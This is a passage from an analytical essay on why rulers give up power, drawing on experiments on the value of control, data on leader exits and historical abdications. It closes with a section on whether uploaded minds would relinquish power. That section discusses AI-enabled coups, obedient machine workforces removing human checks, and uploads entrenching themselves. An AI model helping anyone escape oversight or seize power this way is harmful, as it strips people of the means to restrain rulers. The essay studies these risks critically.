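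At the start of each round, the principal could give the agent the right to choose a card for the rest of that round. Both players could then pay to search before a card was chosen. A search effort of 45 gave a player a 45% chance of learning what every card was worth. An effort of 5 cost almost nothing, and an effort of 100 cost 25 points. The player without the right to choose could only recommend a card.

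Letting go could pay because an agent has less reason to search if the principal may overrule him. In one version of the game, the principal received 35 points from the agent's favourite card, nearly as much as from her own. If both players search as much as is best for their own earnings, a principal who keeps control chooses an effort of 45 and her agent chooses 35. Her expected earnings are

10 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.55 × 0.35 × 25 − 5.06 ≈ 23.3 points.

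The 10 is the value of the safe card. Her own best card adds 30 to that and the agent's adds 25, and the last number is the cost of her search. If she hands over control, the agent raises his effort to 55 and she can cut hers to 25, so she expects

10 + 0.55 × 25 + 0.45 × 0.25 × 30 − 1.56 ≈ 25.6 points.

A principal who cared only about her expected earnings would therefore always delegate in this version. Fehr and his co-authors also ran three other versions, and in two of them she would expect to earn more by keeping control.

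| Principal's points from the agent's best card | Agent's points from the principal's best card | Should she delegate? | Share of rounds in which principals delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | No | 16.3% |
| 20 | 20 | No | 13.9% |
| 35 | 35 | Yes | 35.5% |
| 35 | 20 | Yes | 42.7% |

Principals responded to the incentive, but they still kept control in most of the rounds where it cost them money. In the version with the highest delegation rate, principals who kept control earned an average of 18.4 points a round, while those who delegated earned 26.6. Keeping control earned them even less than the theory predicted, partly because about half of the agents without control did no searching.

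Excessive pessimism about their agents does not fully explain why principals kept control. Fehr and colleagues asked them how hard they expected the agent to search. In 92% of the cases where a principal kept control in that version, her own answers implied that she would have earned more by delegating. The figure was 75% even assuming that she would stop searching after delegating.

Inexperience explains some of the reluctance. When 32 principals played a simpler game for 50 rounds, with a larger reward for delegating, they handed over control 56.5% of the time in the second half, which is still well short of 100%. The samples were small, and the 42.7% in the table comes from only 30 principals.

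Fehr and his co-authors think that many principals were trying to avoid regret. A principal who has delegated may find her best card and then watch the agent choose his own, so she knows what she lost by giving up control. Principals who saw this happen were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who received the same payment without finding the cards. In another version, a principal who delegated could not search, so she could never know that the agent had passed over her best card. Principals in that version delegated in 67.1% of rounds, compared with 41.3% in a similar game where the agent could overrule them. Victor Amadeus II of Sardinia may have felt a much stronger form of this regret when he watched his son govern and demanded his crown back.

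### Putting a price on control

The card game shows that people give up money to keep control, but their attitudes to risk and to their partners also affect their choices. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz separated the value of control from these other motives. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux repeated the experiment in France and Japan in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2020).

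The method has two parts. In the first, a principal and an agent each plan how they would run a risky project. For example, success might pay the principal 220 points under her plan and 190 under the agent's, while failure pays her 100. Each plan includes an effort between 0 and 100, which is the percentage chance of success. Whoever has control pays for the effort they planned, and an effort of 50 costs 25 points. The principal also names the lowest effort she would accept from the agent. If he has planned at least that much, control passes to him.

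In an example adapted from Ferreira and colleagues, a participant plans an effort of 50 for herself and demands at least 60 from the agent. If she keeps control, she has an even chance of ending up with 195 or 75 points after a deduction for her effort, an average of 135. If she hands control to an agent who plans an effort of exactly 60, she has a 60% chance of 190 points and a 40% chance of 100, an average of 154. Setting her minimum at 60 means that she finds these two options equally good. If she cared only about her average winnings, she would have set it at 39.

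She might have demanded more because she dislikes risk, so the second part measures what the two gambles are worth to her when neither involves control. The experimenters offer her both gambles without mentioning that they come from her earlier choices. For each, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. The computer then draws a random amount and pays it to her if it is at least the figure she stated. Otherwise she plays the gamble, so she does best by answering honestly.

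Suppose she values the first gamble at 130 points and the second at 150. She treated the two as equal when the first came with control, so control itself must have been worth 20 points to her. Each gamble also pays another participant what the agent would have received, so her feelings about the other person's earnings affect both parts of the experiment in the same way.

Ferreira and his co-authors analysed the choices of 274 principals, 89% of whom put a positive value on control. The average value was between 19 and 42 points, depending on the country and the version of the experiment, or about 50 cents to one euro at the exchange rate used in France. The Swiss participants in the original experiment had valued control at 27 points.

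The method relies on people choosing their minimum carefully. Someone who demands an effort of 60 because it sounds reasonable, or because she is used to bargaining, would seem to value control even if she didn't. The result held up when Ferreira and his co-authors checked several other explanations, but they acknowledge that the task is abstract and demanding.

In *Choosing (not) to choose* (June 2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp used a much simpler method with 1,422 people recruited online from around the world. Each person first made ten choices between pairs of lotteries, which the researchers used to find two lotteries the person liked about equally. They then measured how much the person would pay to choose between those two instead of letting somebody else choose. Someone who likes both lotteries equally would be paying only for the choice itself.

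About 54% of participants would pay to choose for themselves, 19% would pay nothing either way, and 27% would pay to have someone else choose. On average, those who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the lottery's expected value, and those who wanted to avoid choosing would give up 9%. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with university students in a laboratory.

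These results suggest that the desire for control is less universal than the 89% figure implies. The two experiments measured different things, because the principals in France and Japan controlled a project that also affected another person's earnings. But the simpler method is easier to trust, and its results show that a substantial minority would rather not decide.

Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured people's preference for making their own choices in large samples of the general population in nine countries. They found that the preference was widespread but varied sharply between countries. Within countries, it was stronger among people who highly valued self-reliance and personal identity.

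### Whether people want power over others

A person may want control because she enjoys having power over others, dislikes others having power over her, or likes carrying out her own plans. The difference matters for judging rulers, since someone who only wants to run her own life could give up a throne without much regret.

Ferreira and his co-authors tried to separate these motives by changing who the agent was. Some principals faced a human agent, and others faced a computer program, with no other person involved. A third group faced a program that decided on behalf of a human who had no say but received the agent's earnings. If people enjoyed power over others, they should have valued control less when no other person was affected.

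People valued control at 37 points in France and 41 in Japan even when they were alone with the program. Adding a passive human raised the value by 6 points in France, which could easily be chance, and lowered it by 9 in Japan. Ferreira and his co-authors conclude that people mainly wanted to carry out their own decisions. They add that people may still be attracted to power for the status and recognition it brings, which their experiment did not offer.

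By contrast, when Freundt and her co-authors replaced the other person with a coin toss, the average amount that people would pay to choose for themselves fell by half, although 47% would still pay something. This suggests that people want to choose for themselves partly because they dislike another human deciding for them. The two experiments leave the motive unsettled, but neither gives much support to the idea that ordinary people enjoy power over others for its own sake.

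### Leaders who perform badly

Psychologists have studied a situation closer to politics, in which leaders learn that they are doing the job badly. *Benevolently bowing out* (2013), by Ratcliff and Vescio, describes two studies in which participants led a team in a simulated online competition. Participants who scored high on interdependent self-construal, the tendency to think of oneself largely in terms of one's relationships and groups, were more likely to give up the leadership after clearly performing badly than after performing well.

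When leaders could blame other people for the result, the trait no longer had a significant effect on their decisions. This condition is probably more relevant to rulers, who can nearly always blame a minister, a foreign enemy or the previous government. A decisive election defeat is harder to blame on others, but even Viktor Orbán, who took full responsibility for his, stayed on as party leader.

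Ratcliff and Vescio returned to the subject in 2018 with *The effects of leader illegitimacy on leaders' and subordinates' responses*. Some leaders learned from a test of leadership skills that they did not deserve their position, while others received results that supported them. Among leaders who felt they did not belong in the role, those with unfavorable results gave up more power than those with favorable ones. In companion studies, participants served under a leader who had either kept power after performing badly or replaced a poor leader who had stepped aside. Subordinates who felt angry and less in control gave less support to the leader who had kept power.

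These findings are plausible, but they need more confirmation than the economic experiments do. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 economic experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction in 11 of them, or 61%. They compare this with 36% in an earlier project on psychology. An effect that appears only in people with a particular trait is also especially easy to find by chance.

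### From the laboratory to government

Many rulers have reason to fear giving up power, which makes it hard to tell how much they want power for its own sake. In the Zurich game, volunteers kept control even when giving it up was safe and would have paid them more. Fear is therefore probably not the only reason rulers stay in power.

It is much harder to say how strong this reluctance would be in a ruler. The Zurich students earned about $35 for an hour's session, and a person who will give up a euro to keep control might not give up a year's salary. But ruling a country is also worth more to a ruler than picking a card was to a student. Giving up authority was probably easier in the laboratory too, because a principal who delegated got hers back within minutes, at the start of the next round, while a ruler who abdicates usually gives it up for good.

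Other differences could make the volunteers either more or less willing than rulers to give up authority. The volunteers had no followers who would lose their jobs when a leader stepped down, and no enemies waiting to take over. Nobody would admire them for leaving, as Americans admired Washington. They controlled only a task that affected their own earnings and at most one other person's, whereas a ruler may command an army. Many of the volunteers were students, but more recent studies used wider samples, so this is a smaller problem than the others.

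Subject to those limits, the experiments suggest that some reluctance to give up authority is common and not limited to people who seek power. A computer had given the Zurich principals their authority at random a few minutes earlier, so they had not competed for it. Fehr and his co-authors think their results strengthen the case for term limits, since incumbents already have an advantage in elections and may try to stay in office longer than is good for the country.

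None of the experiments compared ordinary people with politicians, so they can't show whether people who seek power are more reluctant to give it up. If the 27% who would pay to avoid a choice rarely run for office, and those who would pay the most to keep control often do, rulers will value control more than the average person does. Choosing rulers at random might then produce more who were willing to leave, but many would probably still want to stay.

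People willing to give up authority would be difficult to identify in advance. Freundt and her co-authors also gave participants standard questionnaires about how much control they liked to have and how much they felt they had over their lives. Their answers were unrelated to how much they would pay to make their own choice.

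## What the rulers who left had in common, and where they differed

Even volunteers in a laboratory are reluctant to give up authority, so rulers who gave up real power need explanation. The table compares the main cases. Washington appears twice because his two departures were very different.

| Ruler | Could he have stayed? | What would staying have cost? | What did he keep? | Did the exit last? |
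|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnatus, 458 BC | For the rest of his six months | After that, a clash with the Senate, the tribunes and his own soldiers | His rank and property | Yes, until the Senate recalled him 19 years later |
| Sulla, about 79 BC | Yes | Little in the short term | Loyal veterans, allies in office and his new laws | He never returned, but much of his settlement was gone by 70 BC |
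| Diocletian, 305 | Probably | His health, and perhaps a war with Galerius | A title, a fortified palace and some influence | He refused to return, but his system collapsed |
| Charles V, 1555–56 | Yes | Constant pain, and responsibility for a religious peace he hated | Influence over his children | Yes |
| Washington, 1783 | Briefly as commander, probably not as ruler | Perhaps a civil war, and his reputation | Enormous prestige | He returned as elected president in 1789 |
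| Washington, 1796–97 | Very probably | Four more years of work and abuse | Prestige, and command of the army from 1798 | Yes, and the two-term custom held until 1940 |
| King of Bhutan, 2006 | Yes | Little in his own lifetime | No office, but his son is king | Yes, so far |
| Orbán, 2026 | Only with force he may not have had | Huge protests and lost foreign money | The leadership of a weakened party | Too early to say |

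Sulla, Charles V, the king of Bhutan and Washington in 1796 left most freely, since they could all have stayed for years at little risk. To stay in power, Orbán and the Washington of 1783 would have needed soldiers or police, who might well have refused. Cincinnatus would have had the same problem if he had stayed past his six-month term. Diocletian is harder to place, because nobody knows how hard Galerius pushed him to leave.

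### How rare such exits are

Writing in the Zimbabwean newspaper NewsDay, the political analyst Zamchiya gave a preliminary count of 333 times that African leaders left power between 1954 and November 2025.

| How the leader left | Exits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 112 | 33.6% |
| End of a constitutional term | 48 | 14.4% |
| Election defeat | 44 | 13.2% |
| End of a transitional government | 44 | 13.2% |
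| Natural death in office | 29 | 8.7% |
| Voluntary resignation | 20 | 6.0% |
| Resignation under civilian pressure | 12 | 3.6% |
| Assassination | 9 | 2.7% |
| Other | 15 | 4.5% |

Zamchiya infers from the 20 voluntary resignations (6% of leaders) that African leaders have rarely given up power willingly. But the share depends on what counts as giving up power. Adding the leaders who left at the end of a term or after losing an election brings the total to 112 (34%), the same number as fell to coups. Adding the interim leaders who stepped aside on schedule brings it to 156 (47%).

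These figures don't measure how often leaders turned down a chance to stay. The count covers only leaders who left, so it omits Paul Biya and Yoweri Museveni, who have each had decades of chances to go. It also includes leaders who fell from power too soon to have any choice. Zamchiya describes the exits as "selected" and the categories as contested, so the exact percentages may change.

Elected leaders who erode democracy, as Orbán did, usually leave office before they establish authoritarian rule. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) identifies 27 episodes of such erosion since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left before that point, six times after losing an election and another six because of term limits. The paper leaves out Russia because it was arguably never democratic enough to qualify. Including Putin would make leaving look slightly less common.

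Whether giving up power counts as rare or common depends on who could have done it and what else they could have done. Nearly all early Roman dictators resigned, while fewer than 3% of the emperors in Retief and Cilliers's count abdicated voluntarily. A dictator could go home safely and would have had to defy the Senate to stay too long, whereas an emperor who left might be killed by his successor. About two-thirds of modern presidents who reach their last permitted term leave without trying to stay, but many of them had no realistic way to stay.

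### Safety after leaving

Several conditions recur among the rulers who left, but that alone doesn't show that these conditions caused them to leave. Philip II of Spain had gout, like his father Charles V, and an undisputed heir, but he ruled until he died. A condition helps explain why rulers leave only if it is less common among those who stay.

Safety after leaving power is the most common condition in the table. Cincinnatus, Charles V, Washington and the king of Bhutan had little to fear in retirement, and Sulla and Diocletian had protection. Orbán faced the most risk, because prosecutors were likely to investigate people close to him.

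In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) argues that leaders care about how they lose office as well as whether they lose it, because irregular exits often end in punishment. Goemans thinks fear of punishment explains why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. A leader who expects severe punishment after defeat may prefer a small chance of victory to an early peace.

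The Archigos dataset records only what happened in a leader's first year out of power, so it can make leaving look safer than it was. Goemans and colleagues list Augusto Pinochet as unpunished, although British police arrested him eight years after he left the presidency. In Mauritania, Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz received his first prison sentence four years after he stepped down.

The short window can also make leaving look worse than it was, because Archigos treats exile as a punishment. *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) followed 91 leaders who went into exile after coups, revolts and other upheavals between 1970 and 2014. Of these, 53 went home after an average of more than six years, most with their government's permission. Only about a third of the 91 faced prosecution at home, and about half influenced their country's politics from abroad.

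More than half of the leaders who returned from exile held public office again. 19% of those who returned led their country again, which is about one in nine of all the leaders who had gone into exile. João Bernardo Vieira fled Guinea-Bissau for Portugal in 1999 after losing a civil war. He came home under an amnesty in 2005 and won the presidency that year. Soldiers murdered him in 2009, while he was still president.

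Kubota and colleagues conclude that exile does not generally work as a punishment, which is a little too strong. Pascal Lissouba, a former president of the Republic of the Congo, spent more than 22 years hoping to go home and died in France. But their data cast doubt on the claim in Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) that more than one in three sub-Saharan leaders can expect not to be allowed home after leaving office. That figure combines the 23% who went into exile with the smaller shares who went to prison or died violently, and many exiles return.

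These leaders had been overthrown, so their lives in exile are not direct evidence about voluntary retirement. A comfortable exile could encourage a ruler to stay longer, since he can still flee at the last moment. Idi Amin of Uganda lost a war with Tanzania and later settled in Saudi Arabia. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls such a refuge a "golden parachute".

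International prosecutions may have made exile less dependable. In 2011 several states offered sanctuary to Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, but he fought until rebels killed him. Krcmaric argues that leaders responsible for atrocities now have less reason to trust such offers. His argument suggests that leaders who went into exile after the late 1990s would have better human rights records than earlier exiles, but Kubota and colleagues found no sign of this. However, their comparison covers only leaders who fled, and the argument is partly about leaders like Gaddafi who refused to.

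### Successors and residual power

Charles V and the king of Bhutan left power to their sons, and one of Diocletian's successors, Galerius, was his son-in-law. Sulla handed power to a Senate he had filled with his supporters. John Adams, who succeeded Washington, had been his vice president for eight years, though Washington did not choose him as his successor. Orbán is the only ruler in the table who handed power directly to an opponent, and his exit was among the least voluntary.

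*Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015* (Licht 2022) presents a dataset that separates the kinds of regular exit that Archigos combines, recording how each leader left and whether the next one was an heir or a challenger. In Senegal, for example, Léopold Senghor and Abdou Diouf both made regular exits, but Senghor handed over to his own prime minister and Diouf to an opponent, so Diouf gave up much more control over what happened next.

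Nearly every ruler in the table kept some power, which probably made leaving easier. But a ruler who has left depends on his successor to let him keep that power. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president of Kazakhstan in 2019 after almost thirty years and stayed on as head of the Security Council. His chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, took that post from him during unrest in January 2022.

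Legal guarantees may not solve this problem. *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026) models autocrats who could gain from holding elections, because dictatorship risks rebellion and deters foreign aid and trade. They hesitate because fair elections might leave them with no influence. Fearon and Francois argue that a constitution giving the old elite vetoes is not enough to protect it, so autocrats open the system only when they can keep real control. Myanmar's generals wrote a constitution that gave them a quarter of the seats in parliament, but they also kept command of the army, which they used to take back power in 2021.

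Legal rules gave Orbán little protection once Péter Magyar had a two-thirds majority. In June 2026 parliament voted 135 to 50 to limit prime ministers to eight years in office, which bars Orbán from returning, according to B.T.'s *Ungarns parlament forhindrer Orbán i at blive premierminister igen* (2026). A later parliament could repeal the limit, but only with another two-thirds majority. Magyar deserves some credit for a limit that also applies to him, although a new prime minister gives up very little by promising to leave in eight years.

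Bhutan only partly fits Fearon and Francois's model. The royal family kept command of the army but has let voters change the government.

### Age and illness

Charles V was in constant pain, Diocletian was recovering from a serious illness, and Washington was tired by 1796. Poor health makes power less enjoyable and gives a ruler a respectable reason to leave. But healthy rulers can leave too, since the king of Bhutan abdicated at 51 in apparently good health.

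Most sick rulers also seem to stay. Archigos lists 184 spells in power that ended with the leader's natural death and only 60 that ended because the leader retired in ill health. Some of the leaders who died in office died suddenly, with no time to resign, so the gap exaggerates how many chose to stay. Even so, illness probably leads rulers to resign only when they already have other reasons to go. Besides his gout, Charles had a capable heir and a failing policy in Germany.

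### People who might refuse to obey

All rulers depend on other people, and some of those who gave up power had followers who were clearly willing to go on obeying them. Charles's officials and Sulla's veterans gave no sign of wanting their rulers gone, and much of Bhutan's elite begged the king to stay. But Cincinnatus, and Washington in 1783, led soldiers who had little reason to keep them in power.

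Dependence on others therefore best explains the less voluntary exits, because it can show why a ruler had to leave but not why he left when others would have let him stay. It may still have influenced the more voluntary ones if a ruler expected his support to weaken later, as the king of Bhutan may have.

### Whether honour and principle mattered

Rulers have another reason to give up power when the public honours those who do. Romans praised dictators who resigned promptly, and Washington knew the story of Cincinnatus and cared deeply about his reputation. Charles V's audience in Brussels wept when he abdicated. But a boy insulted Sulla as he went home after resigning, and Caesar reportedly mocked him for giving up power. Many people in Bhutan were dismayed when their king announced that he would step down, so he can't have done it to please them, though he may have valued admiration abroad.

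Admirers think these rulers gave up power out of honour or principle and would otherwise have kept it. Sceptics reply that leaving was already in each ruler's interest and that "honour" was only a flattering description. Honour and principle are also different motives, because a ruler who wants to be admired for leaving needs an audience, whereas one who thinks it wrong to stay should leave even if nobody will notice.

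The sceptics' best evidence is that rulers change their behaviour when leaving becomes more dangerous. Yahya Jammeh conceded defeat in the Gambia, then withdrew his concession a week later, after a threat of prosecution. His principles are unlikely to have changed in that time. Orbán's concession also fits the sceptical view, because he had strong practical reasons to accept such a heavy defeat. Baturo's argument about term limits in *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* also supports their view.

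Rulers in similar positions who made different choices are harder for sceptics to explain. Sulla resigned the dictatorship and Caesar did not, and Maximian tried to return to power after abdicating, while Diocletian refused to. Both comparisons are imperfect, because Caesar had little time to change his mind before he died, and Maximian was healthier than Diocletian and had a son in revolt who could use his help. The comparisons still suggest that a ruler's character can matter, though Diocletian may have refused because he preferred gardening, not out of principle.

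Evidence from African presidents is just as hard to interpret. Carbone and Cassani find that presidents in their second and last term may do more to improve the rule of law, especially the courts, than they did in their first. They suggest these presidents are thinking about their legacy, which would support the idea that honour influences behaviour. But they also mention concern about life after the presidency, and a president who may soon be prosecuted has a selfish reason to want fair judges.

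*Time to go* separates African presidents who leave without trying to break a term limit from those who leave only after trying and failing. Those who tried plainly wanted to stay, but the distinction doesn't show why the others left.

The king of Bhutan is the best example of a ruler who gave up power on principle, because he also limited the power of future kings. This may have helped the monarchy to survive, but a king who cared only about his family's power could have waited until there was some pressure to reform.

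Washington is a more mixed case, because honour explains his political career at least as well as principle does. He cut the argument from principle out of his farewell address, his letters show how much he feared criticism, and he gave up his power over the people he enslaved only in his will.

The sceptical view also becomes impossible to test if a quiet life, a good reputation and a clear conscience all count as interests, because every voluntary exit then serves the ruler's interest. The claim that rulers leave only when doing so protects their safety, wealth or family is narrower and more useful. Sulla's resignation and Washington's retirement in 1797 are hard to explain that way, since both men could have stayed in power without endangering any of these.

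Honour and principle probably did influence some of these exits, but mostly when leaving carried little personal risk. With the possible exception of Orbán, who had little choice, none of the rulers in the table seems to have left expecting prison or death. These cases therefore can't show whether principle would have made them leave if they had expected either.

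## Whether uploaded humans would limit their own power

### The argument from precedent

Anyone who hopes that uploads, human minds copied into software, would limit their own power can appeal to the rulers who left most freely. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some humans have given up great power that they could have kept.
2. An upload would have a human mind, with the character of the original person.
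3. Therefore some uploads with great power would give it up.

The first premise is true of Sulla, Charles V and the fourth king of Bhutan, and the second is close to a definition of an upload. The conclusion follows well enough, but it is very weak because "some" could mean one in two or one in ten thousand. Anyone deciding whether to let a particular upload run a country would want to know how likely that upload is to hand power back. History can help estimate this only if the conditions that led past rulers to give up power would also apply to uploads, and several might not.

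*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) includes a similar argument in a fictional scenario set in 2080. A company called OpenMind has emulated the nervous systems of flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and is preparing to emulate a human brain. Some people in the story are reassured by humanity's "mostly non-catastrophic track record" of getting human brains to act on human values. The argument has some merit, but the record comes from people who grew up among others about as powerful as themselves and had to answer to neighbours, employers and police, so it is poor evidence about a person who answers to nobody.

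The scenario also casts some doubt on the second premise. OpenMind's engineers expect to fix mental faults by trial and error, adjusting the emulated brain's connections and settings until it works properly. In doing so, they might change how the person feels about power without noticing. Even a perfect copy could change later. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that an upload would tend to drift from the original person's state of mind unless someone took steps to prevent it. A careful study of a candidate's life would therefore be better evidence of the upload's behavior in its first year than in its five-hundredth.

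### Age, illness and death

Before they gave up power, Charles V had gout, Diocletian had been seriously ill, and Washington felt old. An upload would have no biological body to fall ill and would not have to age, so it would not have these reasons to leave. It would also not die of natural causes, which probably matters more, since far more leaders die in office than retire because of ill health.

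In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks why emperors and dictators failed to preserve their regimes for ever. He lists ageing and death first, because a lot changes whenever power passes to someone else. New generations also brought new values, governments could not watch everyone, and bad weather or shortages upset their plans. Karnofsky thinks that "digital people", his term for uploads and similar minds, could weaken or remove all these obstacles. A government that controlled the computer its citizens lived on could monitor everything they did.

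The economist Robin Hanson suggested in Extropy that uploads might go mad after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, or gradually lose the ability to learn. An uploaded ruler in decline could hand over to a younger version of himself restored from a backup, so power would not necessarily pass to anyone else.

Boredom may be more likely to make an uploaded ruler give up power. Appian guessed that Sulla had tired of power after only a few years, and an upload running faster than a human brain would experience far more time in which to tire of it. But a bored ruler can give up the dull duties and keep the rest, as Japan's retired emperors did when they left the ceremonies to child successors.

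### Replacing soldiers and officials

Pinochet and Jammeh both left after military men refused to back them. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. If machines could do all these jobs, a ruler might make them loyal to him alone. Strikes would then achieve little, and he could replace the supporters who had helped him take over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that a dictator could use a police force of drones and robots to suppress uprisings.

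Such machines would help a biological dictator as much as an uploaded one, and they may well exist before uploads do. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, reports that whole brain emulations are unlikely in the near term and, if they ever arrive, will probably do so in the distant future or after AI with general human-level abilities. The first upload to hold great power might therefore have an obedient workforce from the start.

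An upload could also staff a government with copies of itself, and Karnofsky suggests that powerful people might use copies to watch and police everyone else. Copies could be worse servants than machines, though. Hanson wrote in Extropy that he expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. If a man seized power because he hated taking orders, the copies in his army would hate taking orders too. Each would remember being the ruler and might think he had an equal claim to rule.

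An uploaded ruler would also depend on others in a way no emperor did, because somebody has to run the computer. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Karnofsky notes that whoever controls a digital person's virtual environment could have almost unlimited control over that person. An engineer with the right password could remove an uploaded ruler more easily than the emperors' bodyguard, the Praetorian Guard, could remove an emperor. An upload would therefore probably start out very dependent on others and become less so only as it gained control of its own hardware, electricity and repairs.

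### A ruler who can ignore protests

Little, Tucker and LaGatta's model of elections and protest helps to show what happens as a ruler depends less on citizens. The ruler gets *y* for leaving and 1 − *r* for staying, where *r* is the share of citizens who protest. Staying is therefore worth nothing if everyone protests, which assumes that the ruler needs everyone.

To relax that assumption, let *d* be the ruler's dependence, from 0 if he needs nobody to 1 if he needs everybody. (In the original model, the same letter stands for a citizen's dislike of the ruler.) Staying now pays

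1 − *d* × *r*

and the ruler leaves if he expects *r* to be greater than (1 − *y*)/*d*. Little and his co-authors did not propose this extension, and the numbers below are invented. The table shows what share of citizens would have to protest to make leaving worthwhile.

| Dependence (*d*) | Ruler with *y* = 0.7 | Ruler with *y* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 30% | More than 10% |
| 0.6 | More than 50% | More than 17% |
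| 0.4 | More than 75% | More than 25% |
| 0.2 | No protest is enough | More than 50% |
| 0.05 | No protest is enough | No protest is enough |

When *y* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.2, staying in power is still worth 0.8 to the ruler if every citizen protests, so the ruler stays. A safer or more pleasant retirement can make up for some of the lost dependence. If it raises *y* to 0.9, a protest by just over half the citizens is again enough to make the ruler leave. But once *d* falls below 0.1, the ruler stays even if everyone protests.

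Only the ruler's own motives could then lead them to leave, but the original model keeps *y* below 1, so every ruler in it prefers unopposed power to leaving. Charles V and the king of Bhutan left even though they had little opposition to fear, which suggests that their *y* was above 1. An upload who felt as they did would leave even if no one protested.

It is very hard to say how many people would willingly give up power. Roman emperors often risked their lives by stepping down, and most presidents who obey term limits have voters, courts and rivals to worry about. Neither group shows what people do when they have nothing to fear from either keeping power or giving it up.

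### Whether leaving would be safer for an upload

Backups might make retirement much safer. Hanson wrote in Extropy that an upload who could afford backups would be nearly immortal, because someone could install the latest one in a new brain and body if the old ones were destroyed. A former ruler with copies stored in several countries would have less to fear from an assassin than a former Roman emperor did. If fear keeps many rulers in office, some might step down once they had this protection.

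But an upload could suffer worse than death. Hanson also warned that someone could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence, and that a thief who stole a single copy could run millions more as slaves. Each backup that protects a retired ruler also gives his enemies another copy to steal. A dictator with many victims might reasonably think this worse than anything Jammeh feared.

Backups would frighten successors as well. Constantine ended Maximian's comebacks by making sure he died, but an uploaded ruler's successor could never be certain that he had found every copy. He might therefore want to destroy or imprison as many as possible straight away.

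Backups would therefore make stepping down safer only if someone powerful and reasonably fair protected them. A ruler who had already crushed every independent court, army and foreign government would have no such protector. Obedient machines could guard a retired ruler as Sulla's veterans did, but if he still commanded them, he would not really have given up power.

### Promises that others could check

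Rulers also stay in power because they do not trust their successors' promises, and legal guarantees may not reassure them. Software might offer stronger guarantees. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines a head of government reprogramming a virtual world so that nobody can remove him. The program would block any action that threatened his position or return the world to an earlier state.

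Karnofsky adds that people could use the same method to stop any dictator from gaining power, or to protect basic rights permanently. A departing ruler and his successor could agree on a program that kept the ruler safe and barred him from returning, and both could inspect it before he left. They would need to run it on hardware that neither could alter alone, because otherwise whoever controlled the hardware could break the agreement.

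People might also be able to inspect the ruler's mind. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson expects that anyone with direct access to the computers running an upload could read the surface of its thoughts. He thinks rebels could hide their plans by talking indirectly. An ambitious ruler could presumably learn to do the same. The inspectors would also gain a great deal of power over the ruler.

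Uploading could also make character easier to test. Karnofsky expects digital people to experiment with copies of themselves, for instance by having a copy meditate for several years to find out whether it helps. Someone could test a candidate for high office the same way, by giving a thousand copies of the candidate ten years of simulated power and counting how many stepped down. The result would be something close to a base rate for a single person, which is much better evidence than Franco had when he chose Juan Carlos as his successor.

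The obvious weakness is that a copy who suspected a test might give up power just to pass it, much as Juan Carlos swore loyalty to Franco's principles while Franco was watching. The test would also create a thousand people and make them live through it. Karnofsky warns that experimenting on digital people without proper consent could lead to enormous abuse. The original person's consent may not be enough for copies who regret it in their third year.

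### Ten people or ten copies

Suppose ten people each hold great power and each has a 90% chance of giving it up. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten give it up is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Each would need about a 99% chance of giving up power for the chance that all ten do so to reach 90%.

Now suppose the ten are copies of one person and always decide alike. They have a 90% chance of all giving up power and a 10% chance of all keeping it. Copies therefore look safer if a single person who keeps power can dominate everyone else. But if any six who accept limits could restrain the other four, ten independent people are the better choice, because at least six of them would accept limits 99.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the copies.

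Neither case is very realistic. Copies would diverge as their experiences differed, and Hanson suggested in Extropy that someone with a million copies would try hard to differ from them. Separate people also influence one another. One ruler might refuse to disarm until his rivals did, or feel ashamed to be the last to leave.

Hanson thought that if uploading was expensive and copying was cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. If one of those people was drawn to power, a large part of the workforce would share that weakness.

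### Long lives and second thoughts

A ruler who lives for centuries has more chances to give up power permanently. If he has a 1% chance of doing so each year, there is a 63% chance that he will do it within a hundred years. But if he has only promised to limit his power and can go back on it, he also has more chances to break that promise. If he has a 1% chance of breaking it each year, there is only a 37% chance that he will have kept it after a century. An upload running at 260 times human speed, as in one of Hanson's examples, would experience that century in less than five months.

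The outcome depends heavily on which decisions are permanent. If a ruler each year has a 1% chance of giving up power irreversibly and a 2% chance of making it permanent, he will eventually do one or the other, and two times out of three he will make it permanent. Karnofsky thinks a permanent regime becomes more likely over time for a similar reason. A society that has avoided one can still adopt one later, while a few years under a government that wants one might be enough to establish it indefinitely.

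These examples assume a constant yearly chance, which is unlikely. Someone who has turned down power once may find it easier to do so again. Diocletian seems to have been content growing vegetables by the time Maximian asked him to return. But Victor Amadeus II soon wanted his throne back, and failed only because soldiers and ministers now obeyed his son. An upload who kept a private army of machines in retirement would not need human soldiers or ministers to take power back.

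### Hanson's reply to Karnofsky

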